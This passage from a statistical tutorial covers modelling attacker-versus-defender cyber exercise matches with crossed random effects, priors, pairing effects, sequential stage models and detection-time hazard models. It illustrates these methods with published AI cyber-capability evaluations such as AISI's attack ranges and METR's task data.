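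Crossed teams and scenarios are not independent of each other, unlike the groups in both of Sterzinger and Kosmidis's data sets. The argument that the estimates stay finite still holds, because it requires only a likelihood that can't exceed 1 and a penalty that falls without limit. The large-sample results don't automatically apply, but they would be little help with 18 matches anyway.

### Averaging over τ

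A penalty still produces a single value of τ, and the model then treats that value as known. A full Bayesian fit instead gives τ a prior and estimates it jointly with everything else. For the match model, with separate spreads for teams and scenarios, the joint posterior is proportional to

P(results | μ, θ, δ, β) × p(δ | τ_team) × p(β | τ_scenario) × p(τ_team) × p(τ_scenario) × p(μ, θ)

The last three factors are priors. A standard deviation can't be negative, so common priors for τ are the positive halves of a normal or Student t distribution. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 has a median of 0.67 and a 95th percentile of 1.96. A half-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same scale has a similar median of 0.76, but its 95th percentile is 3.2.

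Logits are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert τ into the range of an average attacker's chances of success against the middle 95% of teams.

| τ | Range of the attacker's chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% to 73% |
| 1 | 12% to 88% |
| 2 | 2% to 98% |
| 5 | Practically 0% to 100% |

A half-normal prior on τ with scale 1 allows teams to differ widely but makes it unlikely that most matches have a nearly certain outcome. This seems reasonable for teams that qualified for the same competition. If the data mix students and professionals without a covariate to distinguish them, the half-t is safer because it has a longer tail. A supposedly neutral prior, such as a uniform one from 0 to 100, is a poor choice. The uniform prior puts half its probability on τ above 50, where nearly every team would almost always or almost never beat an average attacker.

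The estimate for D6 is an average over all the plausible values of τ, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(δ_D6 | results) = ∫ p(δ_D6 | τ, results) × p(τ | results) dτ

The next table applies this to the simplified model with three half-normal priors. The last column also averages over the uncertainty in D6's strength.

| Scale of the prior | Posterior median of τ | 95% of the posterior lies below | Average attacker's chance against D6 |
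|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.37 |

Quadrupling the scale of the prior lowers the attacker's chance from 45% to 37%. Quadrupling a fixed τ from 0.5 to 2 lowers it from 42% to 15%. The average is less sensitive because the five mixed records make large values of τ less probable, so a wide prior doesn't lead to an equally wide posterior. Still, all three posteriors depend heavily on the prior, so an analyst with six teams should publish a table like this one rather than a single row.

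Averaging also gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. Chung, Gelman and colleagues criticise the usual practice of estimating the spread by maximum likelihood and then treating it as known, because this leaves out prior information and understates the uncertainty. With τ fixed at 0, the interval for D6 has zero width. Data from earlier events of the same kind could provide a better prior if the teams were selected in a similar way.

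### Computing the fit

To find the likelihood of a given τ, a program must average over every possible combination of random effects. For logistic models, this average is an integral with no simple formula, and programs differ mainly in how they handle it.

Adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature evaluates the function at a few well-chosen points around its peak and takes a weighted sum. It is very accurate when the teams are the only random effect, because the integral then splits into six separate integrals. Ten points for each team require only 60 evaluations. When scenarios are random too, the integral no longer splits, because every match links a team to a scenario. Ten points for each of the nine effects would require 10⁹ evaluations. A program could reduce the work by fixing the three scenario effects first, which separates the teams again, but this method fails with dozens of scenarios.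 Sterzinger and Kosmidis explain that lme4 uses quadrature only for one-dimensional random effects.

For higher dimensions, lme4 uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable combination of random effects and replaces the log-probability around it with a quadratic curve that is easy to integrate. This works well when each team has many matches, because the log-probability is then nearly quadratic. It is less accurate with three matches per team. In the simplified model, it makes the invented results 0.54 times as probable with τ = 1 as with τ = 0, when the correct figure is 0.59. With τ = 2, it gives 0.14 instead of 0.18. These errors are modest, but they favour small values of τ, and the estimate of τ already tends to be too low.

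Penalised quasi-likelihood is an older and faster method. It replaces each success or failure with a continuous pseudo-response, fits a linear mixed model to those, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. The approximation is poor when each group has only a few binary results, and the estimated variance is usually too small. Sterzinger and Kosmidis note that the bias can be large when the random effects vary a lot, and that it may not disappear with more data.

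*Mixed model estimation methods for item response models* reaches a milder conclusion from a simulation with the Rasch model. It compared Gaussian quadrature, a sixth-order Laplace approximation, PQL2 (an improved form of penalised quasi-likelihood) and Markov chain Monte Carlo. They performed almost equally well, except that PQL2 and Markov chain Monte Carlo recovered the variance slightly less well. But persons were the only random effect, so the simulation doesn't test crossed effects, and lme4's Laplace approximation is of a lower order than the one tested.

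Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids calculating the integral by drawing thousands of combinations of μ, the effects and the spreads from the joint posterior. The distribution of D6's value across the draws gives its interval directly. Crossed effects pose no special difficulty, since each team or scenario is just one more unknown. The analyst must choose priors and check that separate runs agree. When τ is close to zero, the team effects are squeezed together and the program may sample that region poorly. Writing each strength as τ times a standard normal variable usually helps. With a few hundred matches, computing time is rarely a serious obstacle, so the speed of the approximations is a weak reason to prefer them.

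### Fewer than five groups

A common rule in ecology is to treat a factor as fixed if it has fewer than about five levels (individual teams or scenarios, for example). *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) cites recommendations of 10 to 20 levels in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. A handout from Portland State University cites research suggesting that reliable tests of a variance need at least 100 groups. Six teams are too few by all of these standards except the one from ecology.

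Oberpriller and colleagues tested the rule with simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains, with an average of 200 plants per mountain and 5,000 data sets for each case. They were interested in the effect of temperature on height, and the mountains were only a source of extra variation. When temperature had the same effect on every mountain, fixed and random mountain effects both gave false positives at about the intended rate of 5%, even with two mountains. With few mountains, the estimates of the variance among them were biased and imprecise, but this did little harm to the temperature estimate.

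The choice mattered more when the effect of temperature differed between mountains. In that case, ignoring the mountains produced false positives in about 20% of data sets, or 80% when the mountains differed more. A correctly specified mixed model produced them in about 10% when it estimated a variance as zero (a singular fit), and in 1% to 3% when it didn't. Oberpriller and colleagues therefore recommend starting with random effects regardless of the number of levels, and switching to fixed effects only after a singular fit.

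Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found much the same. He simulated tree heights at 3, 5 or 10 sites, with 30, 60 or 120 observations in total, and generated 10,000 data sets for each combination. The mixed models underestimated the variance among sites, especially with few sites and few observations. The fixed-effect estimates had no noticeable bias, and the reliability of their intervals depended more on the number of observations than on the number of sites.

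This is fairly good news for an organiser who only wants to compare attackers A, B and C, since the attackers correspond to temperature and the teams to mountains. It doesn't help someone who wants to rank the teams or forecast a match against a new one, because both depend on τ. Both studies also used continuous measurements, and even Gomes's smallest data sets had an average of three or more per site, whereas a match provides only a success or a failure.

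For the same reason, switching to fixed effects after a singular fit is a bad idea for short series of matches. With fixed team effects, D6's estimated strength would again be infinite. Singular fits are most common when the data are sparse, which is also when fixed-effect estimates are most likely to be infinite.

Bayesians who object to the rule of five accept its premise but reject its conclusion that the groups should be treated as fixed. Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill give the best-known version of the rule in a textbook passage that Gomes quotes, warning that fewer than about five groups usually contain too little information to estimate the variation between them accurately. Gomes also points out that treating the groups as fixed is equivalent to setting τ to infinity. Someone who can't tell whether τ is 0.5 or 2 has no reason to choose infinity. A prior that covers the plausible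 range is a weaker assumption, and it keeps the estimates finite.

That reply is convincing for the six teams, but less so for the three scenarios. Even if we knew the three difficulties exactly, the 95% interval for the population standard deviation would run from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed standard deviation, so the estimate would depend largely on the prior. Fixed effects are a reasonable alternative if each scenario has plenty of matches with mixed results. With 40 matches per scenario, the weight on a scenario's own results is 0.91 if τ is 1 and 0.98 if τ is 2, so pooling would hardly change the estimates. With six matches per scenario, as in the invented data, the weights are 0.60 and 0.86, and a prior on τ is the better choice. With either number of matches, a forecast for a fourth network would depend mostly on that prior, so an organiser with three networks should limit the published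 claims to those three.

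## Can the model detect that one attacker is especially suited to one team?

If each attacker meets each team only once, the results can't show whether some attackers are especially suited to some teams. The additive model assumes that they aren't, since it makes A's advantage over B the same number of logits against every team. Adding a pairing effect, ψ, relaxes that assumption:

logit P(attacker succeeds) = μ + θ − δ − β + ψ

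Each pairing of attacker and team has its own effect, ψ, which is positive if the attacker does better against that team than their other results suggest. Separate fixed effects for all 18 pairings would add ten free parameters to the ten already in the model, and the invented data have only 18 results. Analysts therefore usually treat the pairing effects as random, with a standard deviation of ω, which adds only one parameter. If ω is zero, the additive model is correct.

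### Why single matches can't determine ω

Suppose attackers have a 0.8 chance of success in half of all pairings and a 0.2 chance in the other half. If every pairing plays one match, attackers succeed half the time, just as they would if every match were a fair coin toss. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) describes this problem and notes that grouping observations into repeated trials can solve it. If every pairing plays twice, its two results agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for coin tosses.

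With normally distributed pairing effects, the chance of success in a single match is an average over all the values ψ might take. This average is closer to one half than the chance at ψ = 0, because probabilities have less room to move towards 0 or 1 than towards the middle. According to an approximation given by Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, the averaging divides every coefficient by about √(1 + 0.346ω²). If ω is 1, all the effects shrink to 0.86 of their size. (Comparing variances, as for the omitted token budget earlier, gives the slightly different figure of 0.88.)

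The table compares two models for three of A's possible matches. One has the invented effects and ω = 1. The other has no pairing effects, and its other effects are 0.86 times as large.

| Match (invented values) | Chance with ω = 1 | Chance with ω = 0 and smaller effects |
|---|---|---|
| A against D1 on S1 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| A against D6 on S2 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| A against D6 on S3 | 0.359 | 0.354 |

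The largest gap is half a percentage point, and it would take tens of thousands of matches to detect.

Even that small gap depends on the exact shape of the logistic curve. Probit regression uses a very similar curve based on the normal distribution. *Mixed model and estimating equation approaches for zero inflation* (2015) shows that the averaging then divides the coefficients by exactly √(1 + ω²), so no number of single matches could determine ω. *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error* (Shklyar, 2015) proves that a logistic model can in principle separate the extra variance from the other coefficients if a known predictor takes at least four different values. But maximum likelihood seems to be unstable in that case, and the abilities, strengths and difficulties in a match model aren't known.

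An estimate of this kind depends mostly on the assumed distributions. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) makes the same point about studies with one observation per group. In those studies, only strong assumptions separate the group's effect from random error, so the results are sensitive to the choice of distribution.

Software may report a value for ω anyway. In lme4, the pairing effect is one more term in the formula:

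```
(1 | attacker:team)
```

The program accepts this term even if every pairing has played only once. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007) warn in *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses* that analysts often include parameters for extra variation when each response is a single success or failure, although such data can't support them.

The problem does little harm for some purposes. The compression applies equally to all attackers, so it doesn't change their order. Forecasts for two opponents that have never met should average over ψ anyway, and the compressed coefficients already do so. Pavlou and colleagues tested this kind of averaging by simulating patients in 100 medical centres and predicting outcomes at centres the model had not seen. When centres differed most, predictions that set the new centre's effect to zero were too extreme, with a calibration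 slope of 0.79 (1 is ideal). Averaging over the centre effects raised the slope to 0.98, and a model that ignored the centres altogether reached 0.96.

If ω is large, however, the first result between A and D6 is very useful for forecasting a rematch, and a model fitted to single matches can't estimate how useful.

### What a second match adds

Let ρ be the correlation between two results of the same pairing, after allowing for the attacker, the team and the scenario. At even odds, the two results agree with probability

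0.5 + 0.5ρ

Suppose the organisers replay all 18 pairings and every match is even. They should expect 9 agreements if there are no pairing effects, and 18 × 0.65 = 11.7 if ρ = 0.3. The number of agreements varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(18 × 0.25), or 2.1, so the gap of 2.7 is only 1.3 standard deviations. Replaying every pairing would therefore double the length of the event and still not reliably show whether pairing effects exist.

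A correlation of 0.3 is also a generous assumption, because it requires a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits among pairings. The last column below gives the number of pairings that would have to play twice for a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| ω in logits | ρ | Expected agreements out of 18 | Pairings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 9.5 | about 2,000 |
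| 1 | 0.17 | 10.6 | about 200 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 11.6 | about 70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 12.6 | about 37 |

Some publications instead define the correlation on the logit scale, as ω²/(ω² + 3.29). *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* uses this definition for patients treated in groups. For ω = 1, it gives 0.23, but the correlation between the actual successes and failures is 0.17. Using 0.23 in the formula for agreements would make the effect look easier to detect than it is.

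In an uneven match, a strong attacker facing a weak team will probably win twice, whether or not it is especially suited to that team. Under the effects assumed for the invented data, with no pairing effects, the two results would agree in an average of 11.7 of the 18 replayed pairings. This is the same number as for even matches with ρ = 0.3, so an analyst who compared 11.7 agreements with 9 would infer a pairing effect that doesn't exist. The right comparison is with the number the additive model predicts, which is uncertain because the analyst has to estimate the effects from the same few matches.

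Using the same scenario for the replay keeps the difficulty constant, but matching results could then mean that the attacker suits the network, or that the team knows it well, rather than that the attacker suits the team. *The Reliability of the Resuscitation Assessment Tool (RAT)* reports a similar problem in a study that combined raters, simulated emergencies and trainee doctors, where the interactions could not be separated from random error. Using a different scenario for the replay removes much of the ambiguity, if the model corrects for the difference in difficulty.

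Learning can hide a pairing effect. Suppose a team is one logit stronger in the rematch, so the attacker's logit falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Without a pairing effect, the two results would agree only 47% of the time. The organisers can include the learning term described earlier, but a team probably learns more about an attacker it has already met than about attackers in general, and two matches can't separate this pairing-specific learning from ψ.

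Replays also provide less information about the attackers and teams than new pairings would. With ρ = 0.3, two even matches of the same pairing provide about as much information as 2/1.3 = 1.5 independent ones, so the 36 matches count as roughly 28. Someone who suspects a particular pairing in advance would do better to replay only that one. If all the other effects were known exactly, about 31 even matches would give an 80% chance of detecting a pairing effect of 1 logit. Software can play that many matches, but a human team would change too much over 31 matches against one attacker to be treated as the same opponent.

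### Repeated runs in METR's data

AI evaluations without human opponents can supply the necessary repetitions. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, which include repeated runs of the same system on the same task.

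Their preferred model, an explanatory Rasch model, uses a flexible curve to predict a task's difficulty from human completion time. Two random effects, one for the family of related tasks and one for the individual task, account for the variation in difficulty that completion time doesn't explain.

The model also has a beta-binomial term, which serves the same purpose as ψ. For each combination of system and task, it draws a chance of success from a beta distribution around the model's prediction. All runs of that combination share this chance, so their results have a correlation of ρ. If the prediction is 0.5, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely when ρ is 1/3, and the chance stays close to 0.5 when ρ is close to 0.

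Browne, Subramanian and colleagues (2005), in *Variance partitioning in multilevel logistic models that exhibit overdispersion*, describe this as an alternative to adding a normal term on the logit scale. They chose the normal term for their data on illiteracy in 5,045 groups of people in India because it fits directly into a multilevel model. That also makes it the more convenient choice for matches with crossed effects.

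Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. A simpler model that treated the runs as independent predicted about 60%. That model used only the system and the human completion time, but two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for every AI system, which would also produce unanimous sets. The excess of about 23 percentage points therefore combines these differences in difficulty with any tendency of particular systems to suit particular tasks. The fitted ρ would separate the two, since the full model gives each task its own difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian don't report its value.

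*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 for repeated runs on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. These correlations measure how much of the variation lies between questions, which includes ordinary differences in difficulty, so they would also be a poor guess for ρ in a match model.

The beta-binomial or normal term also works for live matches, where it again reduces the weight of repeated results. At ρ = 0.3, six runs of one combination count as only 6/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent runs. The size of the correlation doesn't carry over from software tasks, because human teams remember previous attempts and change their defences. METR's data also cover up to 5,928 combinations of system and task, compared with 18 pairings in the invented event.

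### Looking for a particular kind of advantage

Instead of allowing every pairing to be peculiar in its own way, the organisers can test a specific explanation. Suppose some attackers plant malicious software and others log in with stolen passwords, and some teams have a monitoring tool that flags unusual programs. The tool should hinder the first type of attacker more. This adds one term to the equation:

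logit P(attacker succeeds) = μ + θ − δ − β − κxz

Here x is 1 for an attacker that plants software, z is 1 for a team with the tool, and each is 0 otherwise. κ is the extra disadvantage, in logits, that the tool gives such an attacker. The equation also needs an ordinary term for the tool's effect on all attackers.

Every match helps to estimate κ, so estimating this interaction requires no replays, only matches in all four combinations of attacker type and tool. If N even matches are divided equally among them, the standard error of κ is about 8/√N, or 1.9 logits for 18 matches. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 2 logits requires about 125 matches, four times as many as for a simple difference of the same size between two types of attacker.

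The study should also include several attackers of each type and several teams with and without the tool, because κ could otherwise reflect some other trait of a single attacker or team. Ideally, each team would face both types of attacker, both with and without the tool.

Another option comes from test theory, where a question has high discrimination if strong candidates nearly always solve it and weak ones nearly always fail. Teams can have discrimination parameters too:

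logit P(attacker succeeds) = μ + aθ − δ − β

Each team has its own slope a, and the analyst sets the average slope to 1. Under the invented values, A is 2.4 logits better than C against a team with a slope of 1. The gap is 4.8 logits if the slope is 2 and 1.2 if it is 0.5. As long as the slopes are positive, A is the better attacker against every team, so a discrimination parameter can't show that C is the better choice against one of them. It can show only that attacker ability matters more against some teams than others.

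A team has to face attackers of widely different ability, several times each, before its slope can be estimated. One match each against A, B and C gives a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the average slope. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take at least 67 matches per team, even if the attackers' abilities were known.

METR's data suggest that extra slopes often don't improve predictions. METR originally fitted a separate slope for each AI system to describe how quickly its success fell as tasks got longer. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a single slope for all systems by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. The single slope did better on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. These slopes described the AI systems rather than their opponents, but each was fitted to far more data than a team's three matches would provide.

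A second dimension of ability can reverse the order of two attackers. Let φ be an attacker's skill with web servers, beyond its general ability, and w a team's weakness in that area:

logit P(attacker succeeds) = μ + θ + wφ − δ − β

If φ is 1 for A and −1 for B, A's advantage over B is 1.2 + 2w logits. A is 3.2 logits better than B against a team with w = 1, but B is 0.8 logits better than A against a team with w = −1. This is much closer to what people mean when they say an attacker suits a team.

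A two-dimensional model can work with one match per pairing if there are enough attackers and teams, because an advantage in web attacks should show up against every team with weak web servers. But its extra parameters take a lot of data to estimate. There are six with three attackers and six teams. With ten attackers and 30 teams there are 37, and the data are 300 matches, each recorded only as a success or a failure. Measuring φ separately, by testing the attackers on undefended web servers, would make estimation much easier. If an audit also measured w, the product wφ would become an ordinary covariate with a single coefficient to estimate.

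### How well do raters' biases show up?

Examination boards look for similar interactions when they check whether a rater is unusually harsh towards one group of students. Their schedules are often sparse too, with only one or two ratings per performance. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* (Wind and Ge, 2021) found that analysts can detect such biases in sparse schedules, but that the sensitivity of the usual indicators varies with the design. In the simulations in *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023), the many-facet Rasch model revealed bias more readily than generalizability theory, which divides the variation in marks among raters, tasks and students.

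Mild biases are hard to find even with richer data. *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic* used simulated medical examinations in which raters filled in checklists. The researchers altered some of the marks to create bias. They detected up to 90% of harsh raters when they altered more than half of the checklist, but only around 15% of lenient raters when they altered a tenth of it.

False alarms are another problem. Wind (2023), in *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, discusses artificial bias, where a statistical artefact makes an accurate rater look biased. Sparse schedules can make this worse. Something similar could happen with matches. Suppose A has an advantage of 2 logits against D6 and there are no other pairing effects. If an analyst fits the additive model to perfectly measured logits for all 18 pairings, ignoring scenarios, the model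 attributes part of the advantage to A's general ability and part to D6's general weakness. The residual for that pairing is only 1.1 logits, and B and C each appear to do 0.6 logits worse than expected against D6.

Wind adapted a sequential method that distinguishes true from artificial bias more accurately, and it led to different conclusions about which raters were biased. An analyst could search matches in the same sequential way, by allowing for the largest departure, refitting the model and checking whether the others disappear. In the example, B and C would then no longer look unusual.

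These studies still have an easier task than an organiser looking for one special pairing, because a rater's harshness towards a group of students shows up over many performances, whereas A's advantage against D6 shows up only when those two meet. The closest equivalent with matches would be testing whether A does better against student teams as a group than against professional ones, which is a planned interaction with a covariate, team type.

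## What is gained by recording more than success or failure?

Rematches are expensive, so it makes sense to learn more from each match. Besides success or failure, a live match shows how far the attacker got, when the defenders noticed it and when they removed it. These details help most when matches are one-sided, because large differences between attackers don't show up when every result is a failure.

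### Stages as successive trials

The sequential model treats each stage of an attack as a new trial, which takes place only if the attacker passed the stage before. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, illustrates it with the sum (√49 − 9)³. A pupil must find the root, then subtract, then cube the result. The subtraction is easier than the root, but a pupil who can't find the root never gets to try it. For a match, the model is

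logit P(attacker passes stage r, having reached it) = μ + θ − δ − β_r

where β_r is the difficulty of stage r in that scenario. Another name is the continuation-ratio model, because the left-hand side is the logarithm of the chance of getting further divided by the chance of stopping there.

In the invented data, attacker A failed against defender D6 on scenario S3. A's chances with S3 divided into five stages, assuming as before that A's ability is 1.2 and D6's strength is 0.9, are as follows.

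| Stage of S3 (invented values) | Difficulty | A's logit against D6 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gain a foothold | −1.7 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 2. Steal a password | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3. Reach a second machine | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 4. Take control of the domain | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 5. Copy the target file | −1.7 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

If A passed three stages and D6 stopped it at the fourth, the likelihood of the match is 0.88 × 0.82 × 0.73 × (1 − 0.73), or 0.14. Stage 5 adds no factor because A never attempted it. A passed three of the four stages it attempted, close to the 3.16 expected under the model, so this defeat would barely lower its estimated ability.

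The chance of passing all five stages is 0.34, close to the 0.33 from the success-or-failure model. But the effects in the two models are on different scales, because an advantage of one logit at every stage adds up to more than one logit over the whole match.

An analyst can fit the model by giving each attempted stage its own row, so that A's match becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, and running an ordinary logistic regression. *Many-levelled continuation ratio models for frequency of alcohol and drug use data* (2022) treats each further day of drinking in a 28-day period as a stage. It uses the R package brms, whose `cratio` option takes the final count directly, so the extra rows are unnecessary.

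How much information the stages add depends on how close the match is. If the stage difficulties are known and luck at one stage is independent of luck at the next, recording the stages of A's match against D6 gives only about a tenth more information about A's ability than recording the result. Attacker C has a 0.2% chance of finishing against D6 under these values, and recording its stages gives about 15 times as much information as recording the result. Because C will almost certainly fail, knowing whether it failed at stage 1 or stage 3 is much more informative than knowing only that it failed.

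### Partial credit

The partial credit model also handles ordered results, but it compares neighbouring final scores:

log odds of ending on r stages rather than r − 1 = μ + θ − δ − β_r

Linacre's equation for essay marks has this form. Its right-hand side is the same as the sequential model's, so the two are easy to confuse, but they give very different predictions from the same numbers. With the values in the table, A has a 4% chance of ending on exactly three stages and an 83% chance of completing all five under the partial credit model, compared with 14% and 34% under the sequential model.

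The difference comes from what each model conditions on. In the partial credit model, as Tutz explains, a step's difficulty applies only to results in one of two neighbouring categories, and changing it changes the probability of every result. If stage 5 became 2 logits harder, A's chance of failing at stage 1 would be 3.5 times as large. That makes little sense for an attack, because guarding a file better doesn't make it harder to get into the network. In the sequential model, making stage 5 harder doesn't change the chance of failing at an earlier stage.

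The partial credit model suits a mark that judges give after the match, such as a score for the quality of a team's incident report. The sequential model suits events that happen in order. *Item response models for the longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life* (2016) notes that reversing the process may change a sequential model, so stages should run from the attacker's starting point to its objective.

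Attackers don't always follow the order the organisers expected. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the external machines, according to Help Net Security. Recording the external stage as passed would credit the models with something they hadn't done, and recording it as failed would make no sense. It is best to leave that stage out for those runs. Zero Energy also has no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The organisers of such a test can't list the exact steps beforehand, so they have to define stages by what the attacker gains, such as control of any second machine.

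### The 32-step range

AISI's best-known example of graded scoring is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a planted 32-step attack path. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, so its results depend only on the attacker and the network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions of the range in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (2026), updated in August, found that the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and that the two most reliable solved the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from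 the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it once.

The averages include the finished runs, which can be taken out by subtraction.

| Model | Average steps | Runs finished | Average in unfinished runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 18 |

The unfinished runs of all three models got about equally far, so much of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps reflects only that it finished more often. An average also treats all 32 steps as equal, whereas a sequential model would give more weight to passing the steps that stop most attackers. But ten runs per model are too few to estimate 32 separate difficulties, and some steps probably follow almost automatically from the one before. A handful of larger stages would work better, and the named milestones in AISI's plots could serve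 as these stages.

A run that ends at step 17 may have run out of budget before it could complete step 18. AISI stops each run after 100 million tokens and expects that the models would get further with more. Scoring step 18 as a failure would therefore confuse attackers that are stuck with attackers that ran out of tokens. The same problem arises when time runs out in a live match, and time-to-event models have a standard way to handle it.

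### Times to detection and eviction

These models describe a hazard, which is the rate at which something happens among cases where it hasn't happened yet. If an average team has a detection hazard of 0.25 per hour, an intruder that is still unnoticed has roughly a 2.5% chance of being noticed in the next six minutes. A model with crossed effects is

log h(t) = a(t) + v − s − b

Here h(t) is the detection hazard at time t in a match, a(t) is the baseline log hazard at that time, v is the team's vigilance, s is the attacker's stealth and b is how hard the scenario makes detection. Survival analysts call random effects on a hazard "frailties". The frailties for teams and attackers are crossed, just as δ and θ are, and need the same kind of connected schedule. The R package coxme can fit crossed frailties.

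With a constant hazard of 0.25, the chance that an intruder is still unnoticed after t hours is e^(−0.25t). A match in which the team detects the attacker after two hours contributes 0.25 × e^(−0.5), or 0.15, to the likelihood. A four-hour match without detection contributes e^(−1), or 0.37. Its detection time is censored, meaning it is known only to exceed four hours. For a team with v = 0.7, the hazard is about twice as high and the chance of no detection in four hours falls to 0.13, so an undetected attack is evidence that a team is less vigilant.

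Leaving out censored matches, which end before the team detects the attacker, makes teams look faster than they are. In five invented matches of four hours each, a team detects the attacker after 1, 2 and 3 hours and misses it twice. Its average detection time is 2 hours if the two misses are left out, even though the attacker went undetected for the full four hours in both.

| Treatment of the two misses (invented data) | Detections per hour | Implied mean time |
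|---|---|---|
| Censored at 4 hours | 3/14 = 0.21 | 4.7 hours |
| Counted as detections at 4 hours | 5/14 = 0.36 | 2.8 hours |
| Left out | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2.0 hours |

Time to eviction needs a second equation of the same form, with time measured from detection. Matches in which the team never detects the attacker add no data to this equation. If the team detects the attacker but has not evicted it by the end of the match, the eviction time is censored.

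Censoring is harmless only if the time when observation ends gives no further information about when detection would have come. This condition fails if organisers stop the match as soon as the attacker succeeds and the fastest attackers are also the noisiest. The simplest remedy is to let every match run for its full length. Organisers also need a record of what the attacker did and when, because a team's own report shows only when it was written. Some exercises already collect much of this. Elastic describes DCM, a live exercise between red and blue teams in which a separate white team monitors detection, reporting, availability and restoration. The white team combines these measures into a score, but the times behind the score would be more useful for a model.

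Completion times can also separate attackers that always succeed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which a hazard model would include as a censored time. The success rates are identical, but Help Net Security gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

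Speed matters because the attacker has to finish before the defenders evict it. If the attacker finishes at a constant rate λ₁ and the team evicts it at a constant rate λ₂, the attacker finishes first with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The odds are λ₁/λ₂, so the logit is ln λ₁ − ln λ₂. This is the additive model again, with the log of the attacker's rate as ability and the log of the team's rate as strength. Against a hypothetical team that takes a median of four hours to evict an intruder, the two AI models would win 21% and 9% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real attacks don't finish at a constant rate and the Zero Energy times come from a network without a security team, where the attackers didn't have to avoid detection.

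### Why five stages are not five matches

The sequential model as written assumes that luck at each stage is independent of luck at earlier stages. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) motivates the model by giving each step a hidden score equal to the person's ability plus new random noise. In a live match, luck tends to carry over between stages. For example, if the defending team's best analyst is ill, every stage is easier for the attacker.

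Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999) dealt with a similar problem in tests where several questions concern one reading passage. They called such a group of questions a testlet and gave each person an extra effect for each testlet. The equivalent for matches is an effect u, which is the same for all stages of one match and comes from a normal distribution with mean zero:

logit P(attacker passes stage r, having reached it) = μ + θ − δ − β_r + u

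In lme4, with one row per attempted stage and `stage` stored as a category, the model is:

```
glmer(passed ~ -1 + attacker + stage + (1 | team) +
        (1 | scenario:stage) + (1 | match),
      family = binomial, data = stages)
```

Five equally informative attack stages whose results had a correlation of 0.5 would provide as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent stages. Dividing the attack into 32 steps with the same correlation would raise that number only to 1.9, and no number of steps could raise it above 2. An analyst who leaves out u treats the 32 steps as independent and reports intervals that are far too narrow.

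Leaving out a random effect also shrinks the estimates of the other effects. In one simulation from *Modelling correlated ordinal data by random-effects logistic regression models* (2016), the average estimate of an effect with a true value of 1 was 0.72 without a random effect and 0.89 with one.

Leaving out u also distorts the stage difficulties. Suppose attackers have a 0.8 chance of passing every stage in half of all matches and a 0.2 chance in the other half. They pass stage 1 half the time. But 80% of the matches that reach stage 2 are ones where attackers have the 0.8 chance, so attackers who reach stage 2 pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and stage 2 looks easier than stage 1 although the two are equally hard.

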